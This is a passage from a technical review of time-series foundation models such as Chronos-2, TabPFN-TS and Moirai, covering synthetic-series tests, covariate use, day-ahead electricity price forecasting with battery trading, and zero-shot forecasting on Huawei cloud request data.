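Each series has 256 values. The models receive the first 208 and forecast the last 48. Besides the error, the team measured how forecasts go wrong. One measure divides the true values' average distance from the past mean by the forecast's average distance from it, so a ratio above 1 indicates a forecast that is too flat. Another is the share of steps on which the forecast errs towards the past mean, which would be about half for an unbiased forecast.

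| Series | Chronos-2's error ÷ error of repeating the past mean | True distance from mean ÷ forecast's distance | Share of errors towards the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.01 | 1.01 | 98% |
| Sawtooth wave | 0.03 | 1.00 | 56% |
| Shrinking sine wave | 0.13 | 1.08 | 68% |
| Exponential | 0.24 | 1.31 | 92% |
| Wave with changing frequency | 1.06 | 1.97 | 87% |

Chronos-2 continued lines and regular waves almost perfectly, so it does not share the weakness on cycles that SynTSBench found in Chronos-Bolt. It failed on the wave with a changing frequency, where its error was slightly higher than if it had just repeated the past mean.

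Ghoroghchian and colleagues report that across the trend and periodic series, Chronos-2 erred towards the mean 69% of the time, compared with 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai. They call this a systematic bias. These percentages reflect only the direction of each error, not its size. On the straight line, 98% of Chronos-2's errors were on the side of the mean, yet its total error was 1% of the baseline's. The bias matters to a buyer on the exponential and the changing wave, where the errors are large.

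On exponentials, Chronos-2's forecast climbed about half as fast as the true series, which changed 1.9 times as much from step to step. Forecasting slower growth is often useful on real data, because epidemics and product launches that start out exponential eventually slow down, and a model trained on real series would be expected to reflect that. Slower forecasts are a drawback in the early weeks of an outbreak, when growth has not yet slowed and planners most need the forecast.

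No model can predict the next values of noise or a random walk, but Chronos-2 did almost as well as possible on both. For several kinds of noise, its error equalled that of repeating the past mean. For random walks, its error was 2% higher than that of repeating the last value, which is the best possible forecast. Adding an unrelated second series did not change Chronos-2's error on random walks, but it more than quadrupled the errors of Moirai and Toto.

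### Covariates that lead the target

Some covariates change before the target does. Rain upstream raises a river downstream hours later, and a rise in infections fills hospital beds the following week. The strictest test of this pattern in SimpleTimeBench gives the model a covariate that is an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps earlier. A model could forecast the next 48 steps with zero error by copying the covariate's last 48 values.

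Chronos-2 barely used them. On random walks, its error relative to repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. On normally distributed noise, its error relative to repeating the mean stayed at 1.00. It improved more on exponentials, where its error relative to the mean fell from 0.24 to 0.16. The test used a delay of 48 steps, which is longer than the 30 or so that Chronos-2 handles best.

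Two tests on real data used shorter delays. In the first, Ghoroghchian and colleagues collected hourly flow at two gauges on the Delaware River from March to September 2024. Water takes roughly 14 hours to travel the 100 miles from Montague to Trenton, so they forecast the flow at Trenton 14 hours ahead, with and without the readings from Montague. In the second, they forecast NVIDIA's share price 16 days ahead and supplied a covariate that contained the price from 16 days later. This covariate would not be available in real forecasting, but it tests whether a model can find an answer that is in its input.

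The baseline was DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that the team trained on each series in a few minutes on an ordinary processor. The table includes the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the actual value.

| Test | Chronos-2, target only | Chronos-2, with covariate | DLinear, target only | DLinear, with covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River, MASE | 7.16 | 6.74 | 8.82 | 6.69 |
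| River, MSE (millions) | 8.99 | 8.05 | 12.8 | 6.05 |
| River, MAPE | 6.05% | 5.88% | 7.16% | 6.07% |
| NVIDIA, MASE | 10.56 | 9.90 | 11.29 | 4.29 |

The MASE values are high because the forecast errors are divided by the average change from one step to the next, which is small for a river or a share price.

Adding the upstream gauge cut DLinear's MASE by 24% and Chronos-2's by 6%. Ghoroghchian and colleagues conclude that Chronos-2 fails to use the covariate. That is a fair reading of the improvements, but the final errors, 6.69 and 6.74, differ by less than 1%. Chronos-2 had the better forecast without the gauge and the lower MAPE with it. DLinear was 25% better on MSE, which suggests it did better at the flood peaks, where the errors are largest. On this evidence, a flood agency would choose DLinear, and a water company interested in ordinary days could choose either. The test covers one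 river and about five and a half weeks, so a few storms could decide the result.

The NVIDIA result is less ambiguous. The future prices cut DLinear's error by 62% but Chronos-2's by only 6%, even though the 16-step delay is well within the range Chronos-2 should handle.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tested on GIFT-Eval whether forecasting related series together improves accuracy. Chronos-2's MASE was 0.77 when it forecast them together and 0.81 when it forecast each one alone, and joint forecasting did better in 62.5% of the comparisons. The researchers regard this as barely better than chance, but acknowledge that the gain may be small because the series in GIFT-Eval contain little information about one another.

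### Fine-tuning on the failures

A model can fail because of its design or because of what it learned in training. To find out which, Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on 100,000 artificial series per process. If brief fine-tuning fixes a failure, the design allows a solution.

Fine-tuning only on exponentials improved the MAPE and both measures of flatness by more than half. Scaling the input therefore does not make exponential growth impossible to learn. Fine-tuning on all four deterministic trends reduced the pull towards the mean on exponentials by 26%, and the model remained accurate on the other three.

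Forecasts with leading covariates improved less. After fine-tuning on noise and random processes with leading copies, the error relative to the simple baselines fell by about a quarter on the typical process. On random walks it fell from 1.02 to 0.77, still far from the zero that copying would give. On noise with extreme outliers, it rose. The training loss was still falling when the run ended, so longer training might have helped further. Chronos-2 can evidently learn to use a leading covariate, but it learns slowly.

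The last experiment fine-tuned the model on all 28 processes at once. The typical MAPE fell by less than 5%, the error relative to the baselines fell by 1 to 2%, and the model still made little use of the leading copies. Ghoroghchian and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture cannot combine all these skills. The loss had almost levelled off, which supports their interpretation. But they used the same learning rate and batch size in every experiment and concede that other settings might do better, so the training settings could be the problem. For a user with one kind of series, the earlier experiments are more relevant, because they show that fine-tuning on a narrow set of processes can fix a specific weakness.

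### The comparison with TabPFN-TS

Chronos-2 should do better when a covariate's future values are known, as with a wind forecast. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues tested this case in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (ICLR 2026). TabPFN-TS adapts a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables, where the task was to predict one column from the others. For forecasting, each time step becomes a row, and the covariates and the time of day become columns.

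In the simplest test, the covariate was the target itself, including its future values. In another, the target was calculated exactly from three real series, as the square root of road traffic, plus electricity use, minus the square of solar output. The table shows the normalised MSE for two-week forecasts from eight weeks of hourly context.

| Test | Chronos-2, target only | Chronos-2, with covariates | TabPFN-TS, target only | TabPFN-TS, with covariates |
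|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of electricity use | 0.204 | 0.009 | 0.237 | 0.006 |
| Copy of solar output | 0.150 | 0.046 | 0.242 | 0.000 |
| Copy of road traffic | 0.233 | 0.028 | 0.289 | 0.004 |
| Formula of three series | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.238 | 0.001 |

When Chronos-2 was given a covariate containing the values it had to forecast, its error fell by 70 to 96%, so it clearly uses such a covariate. TabPFN-TS made better use of the copied values in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset, context and horizon. With only 24 hours of context, both models still did badly. At that length, Chronos-2 has just two patches from which to work out how the series relate.

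The formula test is more worrying. Adding the three covariates made Chronos-2's forecasts slightly worse at every context length, while TabPFN-TS recovered the formula almost exactly. Berthelier and colleagues do not explain the failure. It may be partly because Chronos-2 scales each series separately, so it has to work out from the context how much each one contributes to the total. The failure is still surprising, because Chronos-2's artificial training data contained links of this general kind.

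The team also generated targets from artificial series. When the target was the sum of two covariate series, TabPFN-TS was better than Chronos-2 at short horizons and about level with it in several other settings. When one of the two series was squared, TabPFN-TS was better in most settings. The most informative test added a share φ of the target's previous value to this formula and raised φ from 0 to 0.8. At φ = 0, the covariates determine the target completely, and TabPFN-TS did best. As φ rose and the target's own past became more important, Chronos-2 caught up and increasingly outperformed TabPFN-TS.

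TabPFN-TS has the opposite weakness, in that it does not extrapolate growth beyond the range of values in its context. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which introduced the model, tested ten kinds of artificial covariate and found that most improved the forecasts substantially, but a linear trend was the exception for this reason. Chronos-2 continues a straight line with almost no error. A retailer whose sales keep reaching new highs would therefore need to be careful with TabPFN-TS, even if it could supply a good promotion calendar as a covariate.

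### When Chronos-2 uses a covariate

Despite these failures, there is solid evidence that Chronos-2 benefits from covariates. Ansari and colleagues measured a gain from group attention on fev-bench, and the model's river forecasts improve when it receives rainfall data. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also found that Chronos-2 reproduced a random walk almost perfectly when it received a copy of the walk as a known covariate, with future values at the same time steps as the target. It did not do so when the copy was a past-only covariate.

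Timing accounts for much of the contradiction. Group attention connects series only within the same 16 steps, so the network has to move a leading covariate's information forward in time as well as across series. The fine-tuning results confirm that the design permits this, but the pretrained model does it poorly. Fev-bench has many known covariates, so it rewards the model's ability to use covariate values from the same steps as the target.

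Timing does not explain the result of the formula test, because all the covariates were known in advance. The autoregressive experiment is a better clue. Chronos-2 mainly forecasts from the target's own past and adjusts the forecast for covariates. It does well if the past is informative and the covariates add to it, as in most business data. If the covariates determine nearly everything, as when a building's heating demand follows the outside temperature, a regression or TabPFN-TS may do better.

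A forecaster can sometimes turn a leading covariate into a known one. Flow at Montague at 06:00 reaches Trenton at about 20:00, so shifting the Montague record forward by 14 hours puts the 06:00 reading in the 20:00 row. The shifted series covers the next 14 hours, and Chronos-2 can treat it as a known covariate with an immediate effect, a case it handles well. The shift must be at least as long as the forecast horizon, or the last rows will be empty. It also works less well if the delay varies with the speed of the water. None of these studies tested the shift. Rerunning the Delaware forecasts with the shifted gauge would show how much of Chronos-2's shortfall comes from timing alone.

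The factory manager can do the same. She can give Chronos-2 tomorrow's wind forecast as it is. For fuel costs that take three weeks to affect her electricity price, she can shift the fuel series forward by 21 days. This lines up each fuel cost with the price it affects and gives her known values for all of tomorrow.

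## Electricity prices

Several studies have tested how well Chronos and Time-MoE forecast the next day's electricity prices. Both do well against simple methods, but how they compare with models designed for power markets depends on the market, the data each model receives and how the forecast is used.

### How an auction sets the next day's prices

In most of Europe, traders bid by noon in an auction that sets all of the next day's electricity prices at once. On Monday morning, a forecaster already knows Monday's prices from Sunday's auction and has to predict Tuesday's 24 hourly prices.

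The price in a given hour is usually close to the running cost of the most expensive power station needed to meet demand, which is often a gas-fired one. Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, approximate that cost in euros per megawatt-hour as

gas price ÷ 0.55 + 0.4 × carbon price

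Here 0.55 is the share of the gas's energy that a modern plant turns into electricity, and 0.4 is the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits per megawatt-hour. With gas at 35 euros and carbon permits at 70 euros a tonne, the cost is 63.6 + 28, or about 92 euros. On a windy, sunny day, wind and solar farms, which cost almost nothing to run, can meet most demand, and the price falls towards zero. It can drop below zero when some producers would rather pay than shut down.

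Prices follow daily and weekly cycles because demand does, but a still, cold evening or a sunny holiday can disrupt both. These disruptions are hard to predict from past prices. Forecasts of demand, wind and solar output help predict them, and traders usually have these forecasts before the auction closes, so a model can use them as known covariates.

### Five countries, with past prices only

*Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 models, all without covariates, on electricity prices for every day of 2024 in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium. Seventeen are versions of six foundation models, including Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Time-MoE, which the team ran zero-shot with one week of prices as context. The other nine are three naive baselines, three statistical methods and three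 machine-learning methods. The team refitted the statistical and machine-learning models every day on the previous 12 weeks.

Chronos-Bolt and Time-MoE were the most accurate foundation models. In most of the markets, their MAEs were between 16 and 22 euros per megawatt-hour, within about a euro of the best statistical method, MSTL. Copying yesterday's prices gave errors of roughly 20 to 28 euros. Even the largest version of Chronos-T5 had an error about 30% higher than Chronos-Bolt's, and in Germany no version of Chronos-T5 was significantly better than copying yesterday's prices.

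MSTL splits a series into a trend, a daily cycle, a weekly cycle and a remainder. To estimate the daily cycle, it smooths the 18:00 prices across successive days and does the same for every other hour, so each hour's effect can change slowly from week to week. It subtracts this cycle, estimates the weekly cycle in the same way from what is left, and repeats both steps to refine the two cycles. It then smooths the rest to get the trend. To forecast, the software extends the series without its cycles by exponential smoothing, then adds the latest daily and weekly cycles. If the forecast without cycles is 85 euros, the 18:00 effect is +30 and the Saturday evening effect is −12, the forecast for Saturday at 18:00 is 103 euros.

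In the detailed results, the only foundation model to significantly beat MSTL was Chronos-Bolt Small, in France, although the abstract reports that none did. This one success could easily be due to chance, because comparing 17 foundation models with MSTL in five countries took 85 Diebold-Mariano tests, each with a lenient 10% threshold. In Germany, MSTL significantly beat every other model, including both versions of Time-MoE, except Chronos-Bolt Small and a penalised linear regression.

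Time-MoE looked best on a third score, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each error by the sum of the absolute actual and forecast prices. This score depends heavily on hours with low prices. A forecast of 5 euros for a price of 1 counts as an error of 67%, while a forecast of 104 for a price of 100 counts as 2%. A forecast of 5 for a price of −5 counts as 100%, as does a forecast of 1 for a price of −1. On SMAPE, repeating the last known price for the whole day did better than copying the previous day's 24 prices. MAE is a better measure for a manager when a 4-euro error costs the same at any price level.

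Model size made little difference. Chronos-Bolt Mini, with 21 million parameters, did about as well as the Base version with 205 million, and the larger version of TimesFM did worse than the smaller one.

The design handicapped the foundation models by giving them little price history. Chronos-Bolt and Time-MoE accept thousands of past values, but each received 168, which include only one Sunday. That is not enough to separate the usual weekend drop from the effect of that day's wind. MSTL had 12 Sundays. The design also handicapped the foundation models' rivals, because Hornek and colleagues ran the other methods on default settings and left out models developed for electricity prices, along with the covariates those models rely on. The study therefore shows that the better foundation models roughly match a good simple method on a short price history, but it provides no evidence about specialised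 models.

### LEAR and the distributional network

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares foundation models with two specialised models that are standard benchmarks in the field.

LEAR (Lasso-estimated autoregression) is a set of 24 linear regressions, one for each hour of the day. Each has about 250 inputs: all 24 prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, hourly forecasts of demand and renewable output, the latest prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits, and the day of the week. The regression chooses its coefficients to minimise

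sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the absolute coefficients

The second term is a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes inputs that help little. A larger λ removes more of them. Without the penalty, 56 days of data could not determine 250 coefficients. Lipiecki and Weron fit LEAR on the last 56, 84, 728 and 1,092 days and average the four forecasts. The short windows adapt quickly when the market changes, and the long ones give more stable estimates.

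LEAR forecasts a single price for each hour. To get a range, Lipiecki and Weron use conformal prediction, which adds the spread of the previous year's errors to the forecast. If the price exceeded the forecast by more than 40 euros on 5% of days, the 0.95 quantile is the forecast plus 40 euros. This range widens only slowly when the market becomes riskier.

The distributional network has the same inputs and two hidden layers. For each hour, it outputs the four parameters of a Johnson's SU distribution, whose quantile at level q is

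ξ + λ × sinh((z − γ) ÷ δ)

Here z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. The parameters ξ and λ set the location and scale, γ the asymmetry and δ the thickness of the tails. With ξ = 80, λ = 20, γ = 0 and δ = 1, the median is 80 euros, the 0.95 quantile is 130 and the 0.99 quantile is 181. A normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20 would put the upper two quantiles at 113 and 127. The network can forecast that a spike is possible, and because it recomputes these parameters each day, it can widen the range on risky days. The network has only about 0.4 million parameters of its own, but Lipiecki and Weron retrain four copies of it every day on nearly four years of data and retune its settings every year.

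### Three markets over five years

Lipiecki and Weron tested nine versions of foundation models zero-shot on electricity prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the 2022 energy crisis. All the models in the table except Moirai-2 used the covariates. The table gives the MAE and the CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour.

| Model | Germany, MAE | Germany, CRPS | Poland, MAE | Poland, CRPS | Spain, MAE | Spain, CRPS |
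|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 9.15 | 13.25 | 9.61 | 11.18 | 8.15 |
| TabPFN-2 | 12.62 | 9.55 | 13.47 | 9.90 | 11.01 | 8.29 |
| Distributional network | 14.58 | 10.70 | 14.97 | 10.96 | 12.66 | 9.30 |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 12.23 | 14.86 | 11.44 | 13.33 | 10.06 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 11.80 | 14.76 | 10.74 | 12.94 | 9.46 |
| Chronos-2, synthetic data only | 15.77 | 11.53 | 14.61 | 10.62 | 13.23 | 9.66 |
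| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 14.26 | 16.82 | 12.75 | 13.88 | 10.54 |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 16.20 | 18.21 | 13.37 | 15.33 | 11.33 |

Only the TabPFN family beat both specialised models in every market and on every score. TabPFN is the table-based model behind TabPFN-TS, and here each past day is one row of the table. TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12 to 15% lower than the distributional network's, and the time-series version, TabPFN-TS-3, did nearly as well. Neither version is free for commercial use, but the older TabPFN-2 is, and it was almost as accurate.

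Chronos-2 was about level with LEAR on MAE and better on CRPS in all three markets. Its MAE was 11% higher than the distributional network's in Germany, 2% higher in Spain and 1% lower in Poland. The difference in Poland was statistically significant, but at 0.21 euros it would matter little to most buyers. Someone without the staff to retrain four networks a day can therefore get similar accuracy from Chronos-2 in Poland and Spain, but noticeably worse accuracy in Germany.

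TabPFN may lead because it makes better use of covariates that largely determine the target, as TabPFN-TS did in Berthelier and colleagues' artificial tests. Germany gets much of its electricity from wind and sun, so tomorrow's weather strongly affects its prices.

Leakage probably did not help Chronos-2 much. Lipiecki and Weron could not rule out that its real training data overlapped with the test years, but the version trained only on synthetic data, which cannot contain real prices, performed slightly better than the standard model in Germany and Poland and slightly worse in Spain.

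### The arrangement of the input

Lipiecki and Weron gave Chronos-2 the data in an unusual form. They made each hour of the day a separate daily series, so the model forecast 24 targets together, alongside 52 covariate series. This put 76 series in one group, while the artificial groups in Chronos-2's training had at most 32. The obvious alternative is a single hourly price series with a few hourly covariates. Lipiecki and Weron used an hourly series for Moirai-2 because it worked better in early trials, but they report no such trial for Chronos-2.

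Another study suggests that the setup could matter. In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) used data from the US service GridStatus to forecast each day of 2025. They gave every foundation model 2,048 hours of past data (about 85 days), with demand, solar output and fuel prices as covariates. Chronos-2 outperformed all the specialised models.

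| Model | MAE | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 4.11 | 1.63 |
| CING-LEAR | 4.20 | 1.66 |
| TabPFN-TS with covariates | 4.52 | 1.79 |
| AutoARIMA with covariates | 4.64 | 1.96 |
| Chronos-2, prices only | 4.70 | 1.87 |
| Neural network designed for electricity prices | 4.94 | 1.94 |
| LEAR | 5.02 | 1.99 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.79 | – |

Ezzat helped develop CING-LEAR, a newer relative of LEAR, so any bias among the testers would not have favoured Chronos-2. Adding covariates cut Chronos-2's MAE by 13%. Without them, Chronos-2 was no better than AutoARIMA with covariates.

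These results reverse Lipiecki and Weron's ranking of Chronos-2 and TabPFN, and Chronos-2's error is 18% lower than LEAR's, whereas the two were about equal in their study. The studies differ in markets, years, TabPFN-TS version and amount of history. The 85 days used here is short for a tabular model that had almost four years of rows in the European study. No published test shows which of these differences explains the discrepancy. The manager can try both arrangements on her own data in an afternoon.

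Pan and Ezzat also tested the models on data from a 2014 forecasting competition whose entrants' scores are public. None of the foundation models ranked in the top five. Among 33 entries, Toto-1.0 came eighth and Chronos-2 with covariates came ninth. TiDE, a general neural network they trained on the competition data, came second, but its error on the 2025 data was 38% higher than that of Chronos-2 with covariates. The competition ranking is based on twelve forecast days, so it is much weaker evidence than results from a full year.

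Pan and Ezzat also compared errors on the 2025 data during price spikes, defined as the lowest and highest 5% of prices, with errors in the remaining hours. Chronos-2 with covariates and CING-LEAR were the best individual models in both spike and non-spike hours. The statistical methods were weakest at very low prices, including negative ones, while the foundation models performed more evenly across the two extremes. A factory that can shift its load to cheap hours needs good forecasts of very low prices as much as of very high ones.

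### Trading with a battery

Lipiecki and Weron also measured how much money the forecasts would earn. Each day, a trader with a 1 megawatt-hour battery picks an hour to buy and a later hour to sell. The battery loses 5% when it charges and 5% when it discharges, and each cycle costs 25 euros in wear and other expenses. The expected profit is

0.95 × selling price − buying price ÷ 0.95 − 25

If the model forecasts 40 euros at 14:00 and 120 euros at 19:00, this comes to 114 − 42 − 25, or about 47 euros. The trader trades only if this figure is positive.

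In the simplest strategy, the trader accepts whatever prices the auction sets. In the others, she sets price limits using the forecast's quantiles. At the 90% setting, she buys only if the price is below its forecast 0.95 quantile and sells only if the price is above its forecast 0.05 quantile. At the 50% setting, the quantiles are 0.75 and 0.25, so she trades less often. The exchange carries out both orders or neither. The table gives total profits in Germany over the five years, in euros.

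| Model | CRPS | No limits | 90% setting | 70% setting | 50% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 99,013 | 80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 105,989 | 85,416 |
| Distributional network | 10.70 | 130,434 | 122,825 | 104,520 | 86,123 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 129,689 | 122,257 | 103,184 | 85,528 |
| LEAR | 12.23 | 128,843 | 115,036 | 92,585 | 74,324 |
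| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 121,823 | 115,909 | 95,257 | 72,350 |

With no limits, large differences in accuracy led to small differences in profit. Moirai-2 had a 50% higher MAE than the distributional network but earned only 7% less. The trader needs to know which hours will be cheapest and most expensive, and a forecast can get that right even if all its prices are 20 euros too high. Even Moirai-2 earned 85% of the 143,474 euros that perfect foresight would have earned. The manager's choice of when to run her furnace is similar, so a more accurate model may save her less than she would expect from its error scores.

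With limits, the most accurate model was often not the most profitable. The distributional network earned the most in all three markets at the 60% and 50% settings. Chronos-2 earned more than TabPFN-3 at every limit setting in Germany and Spain, although its CRPS was 29% higher in Germany and 16% higher in Spain. In Poland, TabPFN-3 earned more than Chronos-2 at every setting.

The width of the ranges may explain this. Wider ranges give looser limits, so the exchange accepts more orders. Trades were profitable on average, and profits were highest for every model when no limits were used, so wider ranges could raise profits simply by allowing more trades. Lipiecki and Weron caution that these profits are not a proper score, meaning one on which forecasters always do best by giving their honest probabilities. They also tested only one type of battery and one family of strategies. A buyer with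 a different decision to make should simulate it with past forecasts instead of relying on either ranking.

### Fine-tuned models on German prices

All the foundation models so far were used zero-shot. Lettner and colleagues also fine-tuned two of them, ChronosX and the first version of Moirai, on German prices from October 2018 to 2022. They chose settings using 2023 data and scored the models on 2024 data.

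The main specialised model starts with N-HiTS, a neural network that makes a point forecast. Running the network several times with small random changes gives slightly different forecasts. Quantile regression averaging then fits a linear regression for each hour and quantile, using those forecasts as inputs and minimising the quantile loss. The whole model has about 115,000 parameters, compared with 46 million for the small ChronosX.

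In the table, lower CRPS is better. The last column shows each model's results after the team trained it on 14 other European markets and then on one month of German prices.

| Model | Zero-shot | Trained on German prices | Trained on 14 other markets and one month of German prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronosX (small) | 16.25 | 13.86 | 13.64 |
| Moirai (base) | 16.63 | 14.22 | 16.59 |
| N-HiTS with quantile regression | – | 16.87 | 13.60 |

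Fine-tuned ChronosX had 15% lower error than plain Chronos-T5 run zero-shot, which served as the baseline because ChronosX cannot run zero-shot. Zero-shot Chronos-T5 was slightly better than the tuned specialised model, which had trained on four years of German prices. The specialised model caught up when it also had data from the other markets, which cut its error by 19%. Much of the benefit of pretraining in this study may therefore have come from the volume of data, which a small model can also get from neighbouring markets.

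In Lettner and colleagues' zero-shot test of Chronos-T5, even the small model's error was 18% lower than that of the best simple baseline, which uses the prices at the same hour on the last 28 days. This good result conflicts with that of Hornek and colleagues, who gave the same models the same week of context for the same German prices. The two tests used different baselines and scores, but these differences are probably not enough to explain the conflict. The way each team drew samples and turned them into forecasts may have played a part.

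Lettner and colleagues also gave the models demand, generation and fuel data. N-HiTS improved by 5%, ChronosX did not improve significantly, and Moirai became much worse, with a CRPS above 18. This is a weak test of covariates because the team used values from the same hour a week earlier instead of forecasts for the next day, and last week's wind contains little information about tomorrow's.

Every figure in the study comes from a single training run, and the researchers treat differences below about 0.5 as ties. By that standard, fine-tuning made no clear difference to the middle-sized ChronosX, which improved by only 0.24, while the smaller and larger versions improved by more than 2. The researchers did not compare the models with LEAR or the distributional network.

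Fine-tuning the small ChronosX for a single market took 0.49 kilowatt-hours, less than the 0.89 for training the default N-HiTS model. With the 14 other markets included, ChronosX needed 6.9 kilowatt-hours and N-HiTS 1.2. Either amount costs a few euros at most, so energy would matter only to a company that retrains for many markets every day.

### PriceFM, a foundation model for power markets

*PriceFM* (2025) presents a foundation model trained only on electricity market data. According to Lipiecki and Weron, the model covers 38 connected European price zones, takes forecasts of demand, wind and solar output as covariates, and includes a map of which zones have power lines between them. The map is useful because electricity flows from cheap zones to expensive ones until the lines are full, so a windy day in Denmark can lower prices in Germany.

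The fairest way to compare PriceFM with general models is to leave one region out of the training data and then forecast it. On this test, PriceFM's quantile loss was 14.7% lower and its MAE 13.4% lower than those of Chronos-2, the strongest general model. Lipiecki and Weron list Time-MoE among the general models in the study, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of Chronos and Time-MoE, and Chronos-2 did better.

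Training on the target region also lowered the error. PriceFM's MAE was 14.28 when it had trained on all the regions and 16.83, or 18% higher, when the target region was left out. The appropriate comparison for a zero-shot model is 16.83. A trader in Germany or Spain, whose market is in the training data, could expect an error closer to 14.28.

The team that built PriceFM also ran the comparison. Lipiecki and Weron list the other models in it as naive forecasts and general or spatial neural networks, and don't mention LEAR or the distributional network. They left PriceFM out of their own study because its training data run to 2024 and so cover four of their five test years. Nobody has yet compared PriceFM with TabPFN-3 on the same prices.

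### Averaging general and specialised forecasts

Pan and Ezzat got their best result by averaging the hourly forecasts of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR. The average had an MAE of 3.92, compared with 4.11 and 4.20 for the two models alone, and it was the most accurate both during price spikes and outside them. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes. For example, if the true price is 100 and the forecasts are 110 and 94, their average is 102. Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR are likely to make different mistakes because Chronos-2 infers patterns from the context, while CING-LEAR is a regression on inputs that experts chose.

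Averaging the two models' forecasts gave a 4.5% gain over Chronos-2 alone, which may be slightly optimistic because Pan and Ezzat chose the models for their results on the same 2025 data. Averaging still requires someone to build and maintain a specialised model. But a company that already runs LEAR or a similar model can add Chronos-2 without training anything, and can use last year's prices to check whether the average would have helped.

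Lipiecki and Weron describe another way to combine the two approaches, called FutureBoosting. A time-series foundation model forecasts the covariates that are missing at auction time, and an ordinary regression uses those forecasts to predict the price. In the developers' tests of point forecasts, the combination beat both foundation models and regressions used alone. The foundation model forecasts series that depend mostly on their own past values, such as demand, while a regression fitted to the market estimates how those series relate to the price.

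## Cloud computing demand and financial markets

On electricity prices, Chronos-2 came close to the specialised models without any tuning. Researchers have reported much worse zero-shot results for cloud computing and share trading. Demand for a cloud service can repeat so regularly that copying yesterday's values is hard to beat, while a share's past returns contain very little information about tomorrow's.

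### Six models on Huawei's cloud data

In serverless computing, a customer uploads a small program, called a function, and the cloud company runs it whenever a request arrives. The company has to guess how many requests will come in the next few hours, because too few machines on standby make customers wait and too many cost money. Customers create and delete functions all the time, so there is often no history to train a model on, and a zero-shot forecast would be useful.

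Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested this idea on public request records from Huawei, where the team worked. They built four datasets from four regions of China, each with 7 to 18 functions and 30 days of request counts at five-minute intervals. They ran six pretrained models:

- Chronos, in its smallest version ("tiny", about 8 million parameters);
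- Moirai, in its small version;
- TimesFM;
- TTM (Tiny Time Mixers), a very small network that does not use attention;
- VisionTS, an image model whose developers never trained it on time series;
- Mamba4Cast, whose developers trained it only on artificial series.

The models tested did not include Time-MoE or Chronos-Bolt. Each model received the last 520 values, about 43 hours, although TTM and TimesFM could use only 512 of them. The table gives the MASE at each horizon, averaged here over the four datasets.

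| Model | 2.5 hours ahead | 8 hours ahead | 28 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, refitted as data arrive | 1.31 | 1.57 | 2.11 |
| Seasonal naive (same time yesterday) | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.79 |
| VisionTS | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| TTM | 1.95 | 2.25 | 2.72 |
| Moirai | 2.36 | 2.90 | 3.19 |
| Chronos | 2.47 | 3.91 | 4.96 |
| TimesFM | 2.68 | 4.24 | 5.03 |
| Mamba4Cast | 3.02 | 5.06 | 7.94 |

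Seasonal naive beat all six models on every dataset at every horizon. Chronos's error was 1.6 to 3.1 times that of seasonal naive, and the linear model also beat Chronos in every case. Toner and colleagues write that no pretrained model matched either baseline, but in their results VisionTS beat the linear model in 5 of the 12 combinations of dataset and horizon.

VisionTS did well because it mostly repeated past values. On one of the datasets, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with those of seasonal naive, so it was in effect copying the previous day, usually with the peaks slightly flattened.

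### A linear model that keeps learning

The linear model forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of the last 520 values, with a separate set of weights for every step of the horizon. For a 30-step forecast, that is 520 × 30 = 15,600 weights per function. Seasonal naive is a special case, with a weight of 1 on the value 288 steps earlier (the same time yesterday) and 0 on everything else. The linear model starts with these weights and adjusts them as data come in.

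Every 200 steps, or about 17 hours, the software refits the weights W on all the data so far by ridge regression, which minimises

sum of squared errors + 0.5 × sum of the squared weights

The penalty keeps the weights small, which matters early on, when there are thousands of weights but few days of data. The minimum has an exact formula, W = (XᵀX + 0.5 I)⁻¹ XᵀY, so no gradual training is necessary. Here the rows of X are past contexts, the rows of Y are the values that followed them, and I is the identity matrix. On two server processors, forecasting the whole first dataset 2.5 hours ahead took 30 seconds, including refits, compared with 52 seconds for TTM, the fastest of the pretrained models.

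The linear model did best at short horizons, where it could combine yesterday's pattern with the level of the last few minutes. At 28 hours, plain copying was better on all four datasets. The linear model is not zero-shot, because it trains on the target series. By the end of the month it had trained on as much as 30 days of data, while Chronos had 43 hours. But an operator can run the linear model from the first day without preparation, so the comparison is fair in practice.

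Some of the same researchers later combined the two approaches in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025). They leave the pretrained model unchanged and average its forecast with that of a similar linear model. Updating the linear model takes little compute because the method discards the fastest fluctuations in the data, which shrinks W, and uses an algebraic identity to update the old solution instead of solving the whole problem again.

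The weights in the average depend on past losses. If A is the pretrained model's total loss so far and B is the linear model's, the pretrained model's weight is

exp(−η × A) ÷ [exp(−η × A) + exp(−η × B)]

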